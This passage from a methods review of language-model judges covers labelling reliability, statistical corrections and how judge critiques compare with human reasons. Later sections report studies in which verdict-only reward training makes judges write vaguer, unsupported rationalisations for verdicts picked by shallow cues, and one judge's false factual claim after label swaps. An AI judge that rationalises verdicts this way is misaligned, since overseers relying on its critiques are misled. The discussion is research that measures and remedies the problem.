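This also changes how we should interpret the models' precision of .38 on naturalness. That figure implies that the models marked about 64 explanations, roughly two and a half times the 26 that both people marked. But the average person marked about 54, so the models may have marked only slightly more than one person would. They look far worse because the reference counts only explanations that both people marked. An estimate of how often judges discuss naturalness could double depending on which reference the researcher chose. For a criterion like this, rewriting the definition would be better than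 reporting a share.

The models agreed with one another more than the people did on naturalness and novelty. They may have applied the definitions more consistently, or they may share habits of interpretation, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

Direction was much easier than presence. Once two coders had marked the same criterion, they nearly always agreed on whether the judge was praising or criticising each text, with weighted kappas from .88 to .96 for both people and models. (A weighted kappa counts confusing praise with criticism as worse than confusing either with a neutral mention.)

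### Changes in labels and changes in critiques

Haverals and Martin used these criterion labels to test whether authorship labels change what judges write about. Swapping the authorship labels reversed the judge's choice in 32.5% of the pairs and changed which criteria the explanations cited. Among pairs whose explanations mentioned clarity, about 43% had it mentioned only when the authorship labels were swapped, and 15% only when they were correct. For novelty, about 52% had it mentioned only under the correct labels and 22% only under the swapped ones. Mentions of word choice hardly changed. Judges were apparently more willing to call Queneau's experiments original when they knew a human had written them, and more likely to bring up clarity when they thought a machine had.

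The difference between the conditions, 52% against 22%, is more trustworthy than either percentage. If the labeller randomly misses novelty, it will count some pairs where both explanations mention novelty as pairs where only one does, so the total of 74% is probably too high. But random misses should affect both conditions equally, so they can't explain the difference. A habit of marking more criteria in whichever explanation comes first can't explain it either, because that would favour the same condition for both clarity and novelty.

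The labels record what a judge claimed, whether or not it was true. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash first preferred Queneau's haiku for its imagery and didn't mention syllables. When the authorship labels were swapped, it preferred the other text, saying that text kept more closely to the 5-7-5 pattern. This was false, because Queneau's haiku follows the pattern in its English translation and the other text has four lines. Under the coding instructions, such a claim still counts as praise on formal constraints, but a person who checks the facts could mistake that label for an error.

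### Checking one model against another

Checking labels with a second model costs less than using human labellers, and is sometimes the only check. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to imagine being one of four people dividing ten items, and to decide whether to accept their share or swap with someone else. The researchers then labelled the reasoning of three of the models to find the main criterion behind each answer.

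The labeller, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, chose from ten options. They included proportionality, where a person gets at least a quarter of the total value by their own valuation, and envy-freeness, where nobody prefers another person's share. Other options covered responses that considered only one's own payoff or used no fairness criterion. DeepSeek-R1 then labelled the same 4,500 responses with the same prompt. Both labellers succeeded on 4,478, and their agreement on the main criterion had a kappa of 0.70.

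The researchers' conclusions rest on the most common criterion in each of 75 combinations of model, question format and type of allocation. The two labellers agreed on that criterion in 68 combinations, and all seven disagreements were about one model, DeepSeek-70B. According to DeepSeek-R1's labels, DeepSeek-70B chose its criteria differently from the other two models, while GPT-OSS-120B's labels showed it following the same pattern. All three models shared a main criterion in 15 of the 25 combinations of question format and allocation type with DeepSeek-R1's labels, and in 21 with GPT-OSS-120B's.

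Han and colleagues inspected the seven disagreements and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's label every time. They found two recurring errors in DeepSeek-R1's labels. First, it sometimes labelled a response with the property that the allocation was known to have, instead of the criterion the response used. For example, one response based its reasoning on a quarter of the total value, but DeepSeek-R1 gave it the label for half the total, which matched the allocation. Second, it labelled some responses as self-interested because they didn't use the language of fairness, even though they compared every person's share.

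The kappa of 0.70 did not show that the errors were concentrated on one model, which is especially harmful in a study that compares models. The first error also had an avoidable cause, since the labelling prompt included the property that each allocation satisfied. GPT-OSS-120B received the same information, so if it was influenced too, the two labellers could agree and both be wrong. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that models reason about envy-freeness whenever the allocation is envy-free, because a labeller that copied the property from the prompt would produce the same pattern. Copying can't fully explain this finding, since the labels often differ from the property for other kinds of allocation, but the comparison doesn't rule out that it contributed.

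DeepSeek-R1 was also a poor choice for an independent check because it was one of the three models under study, and DeepSeek-70B is a smaller model distilled from it. Blind human labels for a few hundred responses, including extra responses from DeepSeek-70B, would have checked the labeller better than a second full set of model labels.

### A labeller that reads its own writing

In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026), the model that labelled the reviews had also written some of them. The researchers compared human peer reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with reviews by Google's Gemma3-27B. They split the reviews into single weaknesses and questions, then used Gemma3 to label both sets. The labels record, for example, whether a weakness concerns a paper's ideas and significance or only its details, and whether the reviewer gives reasons.

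They checked the labels against human labels for 300 points and tested Qwen3-32B as an alternative labeller. The table gives results for the main measures.

| Does the point... | Gemma3: agreement | Gemma3: kappa | Qwen3: agreement | Qwen3: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| criticise ideas or significance? | 78% | .54 | 86% | .72 |
| give reasons for the criticism? | 65% | .31 | 89% | .73 |
| do both? | 80% | .46 | 87% | .70 |
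| ask a deep question? | 71% | .38 | 81% | .62 |
| connect several parts of the study? | 78% | .58 | 89% | .79 |
| guide a revision? | 74% | .44 | 93% | .77 |

Qwen3 was the better labeller on every measure, yet the main results use Gemma3's labels. The most worrying disagreements are about reasons, where agreement was weakest. Gemma3 disagreed with the human labels on 35% of weaknesses, and one of the paper's findings relies on these labels to show that Gemma3's own reviews give explicit reasons more often than human reviews do, by 12 percentage points. If Gemma3 finds reasons more easily in text phrased the way it would phrase them, some of that difference is an artefact.

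Yang and colleagues guarded against this by also having Qwen3 write reviews and having each model label both its own reviews and the other's. Most of the main differences between human and machine reviews kept the same direction across these combinations, so the directions are fairly credible. The sizes of the differences are less certain. Estimating them would require separate error rates for Gemma3 on its own reviews and on human reviews.

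### Location and consistency

A labeller can recognise a criterion but assign it to the wrong passage, which matters for a measure that counts words. Xie and colleagues tested both recognition and assignment. In their training method, a judge model reads a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, decides whether each rubric item applies, and names the step it concerns. The training algorithm then rewards or penalises that specific step.

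Two of the researchers annotated 664 rubric items from 100 solutions, drawn evenly from ten points in the training run. Spreading the sample this way is good practice because a model's writing changes as it trains, and a labeller that works well at the start may not later. In 89.3% of cases, the judge agreed with the human annotations on whether an item applied (kappa 0.76). When both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time.

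The researchers don't report how often they agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 80.7% is close to the level of agreement between humans or well below it. The 0.76 also combines three kinds of item. Most describe useful steps, which solutions often contain, while others describe mistakes, which the judge found in only 2.5% of cases among correct solutions. A labeller could therefore do badly on the mistakes without lowering the combined figure much.

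Xie and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each of ten solutions. Repeated runs agreed 98.3% of the time on whether an item applied and 99.7% on its location. These figures rule out random variation as a serious problem, but they don't measure accuracy. The judge's location labels matched each other across runs far more often than they matched people's labels, so most of its disagreements with people must be systematic. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not remove them.

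### How label errors change the shares

Labelling errors bias an averaged allocation only if they don't cancel out. In the invented example, the labeller missed 90 of the 900 sentences about accuracy and wrongly added 20, so it counted 830. If it had wrongly added 90, the share would have been exactly right, even though the labeller would have made more mistakes. A labeller that makes few mistakes will still give a biased share if they are all in the same direction.

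If we know how often the labeller makes each kind of error, we can work backwards. Let $p$ be the true share, $s$ the recall, and $f$ the proportion of other sentences that the labeller wrongly adds. The measured share $q$ is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the invented labeller, this gives (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.90, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for words or tokens as well as sentences, if the error rates use the same unit. With several criteria, the researcher needs a table of how often each true criterion receives each label, and solves one equation per criterion.

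The corrected share is sensitive to the estimated error rates. If a small human sample had put the recall at 95% instead of 90%, the corrected share would have been 84%. A recall estimate of 80% would have given 105%, which is impossible. A confidence interval for the corrected share has to include the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$ as well as in $q$.

Constant error rates do limited harm to comparisons between judges. Suppose one judge writes 90% of its sentences about accuracy and another writes 50%. The invented labeller would give figures of 83% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, but the judges stay in the right order.

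Error rates that differ between judges are much more damaging. Suppose two judges both devote 60% of their text to accuracy, but one organises its critiques under headings and the other writes freely. For the first judge, the labeller finds 95% of the accuracy text and mislabels 5% of the other text as accuracy, giving a measured share of 59%. For the second, it finds 75% and mislabels 20%, giving 53%, so labelling errors alone create a 6-point gap between the judges.

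Using the average error rates for both judges (85% recall and 12.5% false additions) widens the false gap to 8 points, with corrected shares of 64% and 56%. Using each judge's own error rates gives 60% for both. The human-labelled sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate error rates for each judge separately. If the labeller makes more errors on code critiques than on chat critiques, the sample also has to be large enough to estimate them for each type of task.

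Measures of focus need a separate check, because stray labels make a critique look less focused than it is. If a critique is entirely about accuracy but the labeller puts 10% of it under clarity, the effective number of criteria rises from 1 to about 1.4. If that 10% is spread evenly over five other criteria, the number rises to about 1.6. Correcting the averaged shares doesn't fix this, because the effective number depends on the labels for each critique. The researcher can compute the effective number from the human labels and from the automated labeller's labels for the same critiques, then compare the results.

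### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Newer methods avoid the assumption that error rates are constant. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. For an averaged share, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

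The first term is the model's share, $m_j$, averaged over $N$ critiques that only the model has labelled. The second is the human share, $h_i$, minus the model's share, averaged over $n$ critiques that both people and the model have labelled. If the model's share averages 83% over the $N$ critiques, and the human share averages 6.5 points higher than the model's over the $n$ critiques, the estimate is 89.5%.

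The method works even if the labeller's errors depend on a critique's length or style, as long as the small set is a random sample from the same population as the large one. It treats the human labels as correct, so it can't fix a criterion that people disagree on.

Its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the model's shares and $\sigma_d$ that of the differences between human and model. Suppose $N$ is 2,000, $n$ is 200, the shares vary by 20 points and the differences by 8. The standard error is then 0.7 points. The 200 human-labelled critiques alone would give 1.4 points if human shares also vary by 20, and matching the combined estimate would take about 770 of them.

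A poor labeller can make the estimate worse. If the differences varied by 25 points, the standard error would be 1.8, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model's labels. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on those labels, so that with enough data the estimate should be at least as precise as one based on human labels alone.

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), rests on a similar idea and suits studies that deliberately label more of the rare or difficult cases. The researcher decides in advance the probability $\pi_i$ that critique $i$ goes to people. Each critique then gets the value

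$$\tilde{y}_i = m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - m_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled it and 0 otherwise. If a critique had a 5% chance of selection, its correction counts 20 times, because it stands in for about 19 similar critiques that people didn't label. One with a 50% chance counts twice. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the average human share, and the researcher can also use them in a regression, for example to test whether longer critiques give a smaller share to safety. Egami and colleagues developed the method for social scientists who label documents with language models. They found that ignoring labelling errors can cause substantial bias and misleading confidence intervals even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right.

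To compare judges with either method, people need to label a random sample of each judge's critiques. The researcher can then correct the difference between judges the same way as a single average. When both judges have evaluated the same cases, it makes sense to label both critiques of each selected case, which preserves the advantage of pairing.

### When a model may replace people

A fixed kappa threshold is a poor way to decide whether the model is good enough to work without further human labels, because the kappa between human labellers varies so much by criterion. In the literary study, it was .71 for formal constraints and .27 for novelty.

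*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual human annotators, of whom there must be at least three. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. A model can therefore pass on a difficult criterion where nobody agrees closely, and fail on an easy one where its kappa is higher.

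Passing the test justifies using the model in place of one more annotator, but it doesn't guarantee accurate shares. A person who overuses the clarity label would also bias the average, but having several annotators would dilute that bias, whereas a single model's bias can affect every critique. The test also pools the critiques it is given, so a labeller could pass on a mixed sample and still mislabel one judge's critiques, as DeepSeek-R1 appears to have done with DeepSeek-70B's. A study that compares judges should therefore run the test on each judge's critiques separately.

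## Comparing critiques with human reasons and other references

Suppose 40% of the text in a judge's critiques is about clarity, and every label behind that figure is correct. To decide whether 40% is too much, a researcher still needs a reference for what the critiques should have been about.

The easiest reference to collect is how people who evaluated the same material divided their comments among the criteria. But this reflects their habits, including their oversights, and a judge can match it without making any correct points. Comparing a critique with the specific reasons people gave in each case is stricter, because it tests the critique's content as well as its subject. But people write down only some of the valid reasons, so a judge gets no credit for noticing something they missed. A researcher can also use a response with a known decisive flaw, sometimes a planted one, and check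 whether the critique identifies it. This test has a clear right answer, but it covers only that flaw and is of little use where quality is a matter of taste.

### How models and people divide their reviews

Some scientific conferences publish their peer reviews, which makes these reviews convenient for comparing allocations. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared 676 expert reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with reviews that eight language models wrote from the papers alone. The expert reviews contained 3,657 strengths and weaknesses in total.

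Each strength or weakness got two labels. The "target" is the part of the paper it is about, such as the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments or conclusion. The "aspect" is the quality it judges, which can be validity, novelty, clarity or impact. Aspects correspond to criteria in this report. For example, a complaint that the experiments omit an important baseline has the target "experiments" and the aspect "validity", while one that the method barely extends earlier work has the target "method" and the aspect "novelty". Both lists also have a category for general comments. If a point names a cause and an effect, the target is the cause, so the target of "the missing baselines limit the paper's significance" is "experiments".

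Shin and colleagues call the resulting distribution "focus". It measures shares of points, not words, so a one-line complaint counts as much as a long one.

A language model assigned the labels, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.80 against human annotations. That is good overall, but it doesn't show how accurate the labels are for a rare combination such as criticism of novelty. A model also helped write the human reference. It extracted the main strengths and weaknesses from each paper's meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the case for the decision, then added details from the individual reviews. This keeps the reference close to what mattered for the decision, but the wording and the division into points are partly the model's.

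Experts and models both wrote mostly about methods, experiments and theory. They differed most clearly on novelty. When experts praised a paper's novelty, the models usually did too, with recall between 76% and 96%, but recall was only between 1% and 11% when experts criticised it. The models filled their lists of weaknesses with complaints about validity instead.

Even the agreement on praise is less impressive than it looks. Only about half of the models' praise for novelty matched praise from the experts, which suggests that most of the models praised novelty in nearly every paper. Their agreement on validity has the same problem. Judging by the models' precision, the experts criticised validity in about 91% of papers. A reviewer who criticised validity in every paper would therefore have a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95, which is about the same as the eight models'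 scores of 0.945 to 0.954.

It makes sense that criticising novelty is harder than praising it, because a model can repeat a paper's claims about why the work is new but has to know the earlier work to dispute them. After Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 582 of the expert reviews, it criticised novelty about as often as the experts did, but its individual points still agreed poorly with theirs. It seems to have learned how often to criticise novelty better than when to do so, which is a general risk of using an allocation as a training target.

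The large share for "validity" is probably due in part to how broad the category is. It covers soundness, completeness and rigour. Under the labelling prompt, a complaint about an incomplete survey of prior work also counts as validity, even though some reviewers would mean it as a doubt about novelty.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

To summarise the difference between two allocations in one number, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_k$ is the human share for criterion $k$ and $q_k$ the model's share, then

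$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 if the allocations are identical and positive otherwise. Here are two invented models compared with the same human reviewers.

| Criterion | Human reviewers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| Novelty | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Clarity | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Divergence from human reviewers | | 0.36 | 0.37 |

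For Model X, the terms are −0.235 for validity, 0.538 for novelty and 0.058 for clarity, which add up to a divergence of 0.36. The novelty term is the largest because the human share for novelty is six times the model's. Model Y has almost the same divergence but the opposite fault, writing far too much about novelty and too little about validity. Reports should therefore give the shares alongside the divergence.

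The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the human reviewers and Model X changes it from 0.36 to 0.24. If a model never mentions a criterion that people discuss, the divergence in the first direction is infinite, so researchers have to replace the model's zero with a small value, and the result depends on the value they choose.

There is no fixed threshold above which a divergence counts as large. Two groups of people would also differ somewhat, by chance and because reviewers have different priorities, so the divergence between two such groups would provide a scale for judging the models.

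### Human focus against known errors

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, repeated the focus measurement with newer models and four automated review systems, including their own. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the procedure from the published prompts and data and used OpenAI's o3-mini as the labeller.

Shin and colleagues found that all the models they tested without extra training focused on much the same qualities. By late 2025, models differed more. In the qualities criticised in weaknesses, GPT-5.1 diverged from human reviewers by 0.49, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro diverged by only 0.09. GPT-5.1 still favoured validity over novelty. The older GPT-4o mini had a divergence of 0.44, but that figure comes from the earlier study's data, so a different labeller may account for part of the gap.

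Teo and colleagues doubt that resemblance to human reviews is the right goal, and they also tested whether the systems found known errors. They had a model map each of 257 published conference papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. They then produced 1,164 altered papers by changing one passage at a time so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. Some changes affected a main claim, and others affected details several links away. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the reviews identified the contradiction.

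The researchers' own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), reads a paper in three passes before it writes a review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. One of the other systems also improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same Claude model, so part of MLR's advantage comes from the underlying model.

A second test used papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. An error counts as found if the review raises a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal comment. The table compares the results with the focus measurements.

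| Review system | Divergence, strengths | Divergence, weaknesses | Errors found in withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 0.316 | 0.164 | 26% |
| AgentReview | 0.299 | 0.058 | 18% |
| AI Reviewer | 0.210 | 0.306 | 14% |
| LLM-Review | 0.172 | 0.072 | 5% |

Of the four systems, LLM-Review diverges least from human reviewers on average, and it finds the fewest errors. It truncates long papers to save space, so the passage with the error is often missing from its input. A system can evidently write about the same subjects as human reviewers, in similar proportions, without having read the whole paper. MLR diverges more from human reviewers, and Teo and colleagues see that as an advantage, since a second reviewer with different priorities can add something. But four systems with different underlying models are too few to show that a human-like focus makes reviews worse.

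Known errors are also an imperfect reference, because someone has to decide what counts as finding the error. In one case, the authors had withdrawn their paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and MLR's review included the criticism that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established. The labeller applied a strict rule and counted this as a miss. MLR's score rose from 16% to 26% under the looser rule used in the table.

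Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. When people read 50 of the contradictions, they rated 34% as not fitting the sentences around them. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms. In the main comparison of planted errors, a system succeeded if any of its several reviews of a paper included a correct complaint. When Teo and colleagues asked researchers to rate MLR's comments on their own papers, the researchers agreed with 92% of the strengths but only 68% of the weaknesses. Authors aren't neutral about criticism of their work, but some of the complaints they rejected were probably wrong.

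### When people write reviews with a model's help

Human reviews are changing as reviewers start to use language models. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 188,198 reviews of papers at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS from 2016 to 2025. A smaller language model labelled each sentence with one of eight aspects, such as summary, originality, soundness, replicability or clarity. Its original developers reported 92.75% accuracy in a human evaluation, but that was before model-assisted reviews became common.

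Reviewers rarely say whether they used a model, so Wu and colleagues estimated model use from the wording of reviews, with a statistical method built on reference texts by experts and by models. Reviews that appeared to be model-assisted had a larger share of summary and a smaller share of comments on originality than other reviews. Reviews in general also became longer and more fluent after language models became widely available, with more summary, more on surface clarity, and less on originality and replicability.

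Because these are shares, longer summaries alone would reduce the share for originality. The comparison also can't show that the models caused the difference. Reviewers who are short of time or unsure of the subject may be more likely to use a model, and they might have written less about originality anyway.

Still, the results are a reason for caution in using recent conference reviews as a human reference. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were model-assisted. A study that compares models with those reviews is partly comparing them with model-assisted writing, so it will tend to underestimate how far models differ from people. Reviews from before 2023 avoid this problem, but models may have been trained on them.

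### Equal allocations with different reasons

An allocation doesn't record what a critique says about each criterion. In this invented case, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell and who was US president at the time. Both answers correctly give 9 November 1989. Answer A names Ronald Reagan, and Answer B correctly names George H. W. Bush. Two judges choose B.

> Judge 1: Answer A names the wrong president, because Reagan had already left office. Answer B is also easier to read.
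>
> Judge 2: Answer A gives the wrong date, because the Wall fell in 1990. Answer B is also easier to read.

Each critique has 12 words on accuracy and seven on clarity, so both allocations are 63% accuracy and 37% clarity, and the divergence between them is zero. The verdicts are also the same. But Judge 2's main reason is false, and it doesn't distinguish the answers, because B gives the same date. If such a judge scored responses during training, it would penalize correct dates.

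The human reasons for each choice can expose this difference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang et al.) measures how many of these reasons a judge also gives, and calls the result Rationale Consistency.

The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a public collection of response pairs with annotators' preferences and written explanations. They sampled 250 cases from each of its four areas (general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks). GPT-5 then split each explanation into separate reasons, keeping concrete points with evidence and removing vague opinions and repetition. The researchers read 93 of these lists and found them faithful to the original explanations. They kept only cases with three to seven reasons, because they considered shorter and longer lists a sign of poor feedback.

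The judge has to list five reasons in order of importance before it gives its verdict. Another model scores the matches with the human reasons from 0 to 1, and each reason can count only once, as in the advertisement example discussed earlier. If $S_i$ is the total score of the best matching in case $i$ and $h_i$ is the number of human reasons, Rationale Consistency over $N$ cases is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i}{h_i}$$

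Suppose the human reasons in the Berlin Wall case are that A names the wrong president and that B is easier to read. Judge 1 matches both and scores 100%. Judge 2 matches only the second and scores 50%. The formula measures recall, so Judge 2's false claim doesn't lower its score. Under the F1 score that the EnGRICH study used, deleting the false claim would raise Judge 2's score from 50% to 67%.

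Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that some with similar verdict accuracy differed in Rationale Consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower Rationale Consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but the test only shows that a judge's stated reasons differ from people's, not that the judge is trying to deceive.

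The scores hardly depended on which of two models did the matching ($R^2 = 0.983$). The models' ranking was also similar (rank correlation 0.85) on a separate set of 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators.

Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The fairest standard for comparison would be the overlap between two people's lists of reasons, which wouldn't be complete either. The limit of five reasons also lowers the maximum score. If a person gave seven reasons, a judge that matched five of them would score 0.71.

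### Right verdicts with poor critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Alibaba, used human critiques to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. A model extracted the core arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, leaving out minor complaints, and compared them. By this measure, the critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

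One of their examples concerns two explanations of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical inaccuracies. Both critiques discuss accuracy, but they differ on whether the second explanation contains an error.

The researchers found far fewer such mismatches in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number. A judge choosing between two responses is much more likely to be right by luck. If it evaluated 60% of cases properly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts would be guesses.

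"Flawed" here means too different from the human critique, so it could include good reasons that the annotator didn't mention. To see how serious this is, the researchers themselves labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. The results of comparing core arguments matched their labels in 92% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which they used for training. With 49 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 81% to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73% to 93% for GPT-5 mini.

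Models were much worse at judging whether a critique was correct when they had no human critique to compare it with. Without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 73% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 49%. This is good evidence that the human critique adds something the models can't easily produce themselves.

### What happens when only verdicts earn a reward

Three studies measured critiques before and after training that rewarded only the verdict, and compared the result with training that also rewarded the critique.

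| Study and measure | Before | Verdict-only reward | Verdict and critique rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Rationale Consistency on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, *RightDiff*, recall of reference evidence | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, *Making Evaluation Explicit*, match between criteria and reference | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
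| Chen and colleagues, *Making Evaluation Explicit*, accuracy on matched criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

Every measure of the critiques fell with the verdict-only reward, while verdict accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1% in *RightDiff* and by about two points in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would have missed the decline in the critiques.

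Training curves also show that a judge's verdicts can improve while its critiques get worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward for verdicts rose almost identically whether or not the critique was also rewarded. In the verdict-only run, however, the critique score declined steadily and ended about 24% below the other run's. *RightDiff* reports a similar pattern over 200 training steps.

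Shorter critiques could explain part of the decline in *RightDiff*. With the verdict-only reward, the judge listed an average of 2.5 differences between responses instead of 3.2, a drop of 22%, while its recall of the reference evidence fell by 21%. These figures may come from different test cases, but a judge that lists fewer differences will naturally match fewer. The other two studies' results are harder to explain this way, because Rationale Consistency allows every judge the same number of reasons, and accuracy on matched criteria doesn't depend directly on how many criteria the judge lists.

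Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label common flaws in each reason. The proportion that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward. Reasons about style alone and uncheckable claims also became more common. The judge gave fewer exact locations of errors and more general statements, such as that the code had a logical error or that one response was more detailed. An allocation could miss much of this change, because a vague comment about a logical error gets the same criterion label as a precise one.

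A likely reason is that careful checking takes many tokens but adds little if a simpler cue, such as length, predicts the verdict nearly as well. A judge that picks a winner using such a cue can then write whatever supports that choice.

### Rewarding the critique as well

The remedies differ in how they score a critique. Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the judge's ranked list of reasons:

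$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k \, I_k$$

Here $h$ is the number of human reasons, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them, and $P_k$ is the proportion of matches among its first $k$ reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge matches two of them, it scores 0.50 when those matches come first and second in its list, but only 0.21 when they come third and fourth. The score is therefore higher when the judge lists the important reasons first.

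When the judge was rewarded only for its reasons, its verdicts were inconsistent with its reasoning. So a judge can learn to list the reasons people give without basing its verdict on them.

*RightDiff* also multiplies the two rewards. Its judge first lists the differences between the responses, then turns the important ones into a rubric, applies the rubric and gives a verdict. The critique's score is the proportion of the reference evidence that these differences and rubric items match. If the reference has $K$ items, only the judge's first $K$ claims count. Without this limit, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per case instead of 3.3. Adding the rewards worked less well than multiplying them, because a judge could earn credit for plausible comments even when its verdict was wrong.

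*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* checks each criterion separately. The researchers first train a second model and freeze it. Given the two responses and one criterion from the judge's rubric, this model decides which response is better on that criterion, or whether they are tied, without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with the second model, so a judge that declares its preferred response better on every criterion loses credit wherever the two disagree. During training, the judge also gets guidance from a reference rubric that it won't have later.

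Removing the guidance from the reference rubric lowered the match between the judge's criteria and the human-derived ones from 35.3% to 28.8%, but lowered accuracy on matched criteria only from 65.8% to 63.4%. Removing the reward for individual criteria instead lowered the match to 32.5% and accuracy to 56.5%. Choosing the right criteria and judging them correctly are therefore partly separate skills, and an allocation can reflect only how well the judge chooses criteria.

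In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique's core arguments are similar enough to those in the human critique. After about 70 training steps, two judges trained this way became more accurate than versions rewarded only for their verdicts. To need fewer human critiques, Wang and colleagues train another model on a small set of them to predict the reward, and keep updating it because the judge's writing changes during training. They report results comparable to having human critiques for all the data.

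Judges that wrote better critiques also gave better verdicts. The larger of the two judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* averaged 84.6% over two benchmarks with the combined reward and 80.3% with the verdict-only reward. *RightDiff* improved from 85.4% to 86.1% on one benchmark and from 71.8% to 76.1% on RM-Bench. The smaller judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* gained 1.4 points on average over the same two benchmarks.

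The best test is whether a judge with better critiques trains better models. Wang and colleagues trained a model with each of their two larger judges. The model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The other two studies also report strong results for models trained with their judges, but their comparisons use judges from other projects, which differ in many ways besides the reward for the critique.

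### How independent the references are

These studies provide only partly independent evidence, because they all rely on HelpSteer3 for human explanations. If its annotators tend to favour certain reasons, that tendency affects every study. *RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* also share five authors and a pool of training data.

Both of those studies compare the judge's output with references written by a language model, not directly with the human explanations. Qwen3.5-397B wrote the structured evaluations used to train the judges, which are also Qwen models. For testing, *RightDiff* used HelpSteer3 cases where the annotators agreed and had Qwen3.7-Max write the reference evidence. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* had Qwen3.5-Plus convert the human feedback into reference evaluations and compute the scores. A judge trained on evidence in one Qwen model's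 style may more easily match a reference written by another Qwen model, even if its reasons are no closer to what people meant.

The creative-writing cases from Wang and colleagues are the closest to an outside check, because different annotators wrote those reasons directly as lists. On these cases, the combined reward raised Rationale Consistency by only 1.4 points over the starting model, compared with 12.1 points on HelpSteer3. Much of the larger gain may come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators usually mention. The verdict-only reward lowered the score on both datasets, by 7.1 points on creative writing and 4.0 on HelpSteer3. The evidence that verdict-only training makes critiques worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that the remedies improve them outside the data they were developed on.

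## Testing whether the critique shows what decided the verdict

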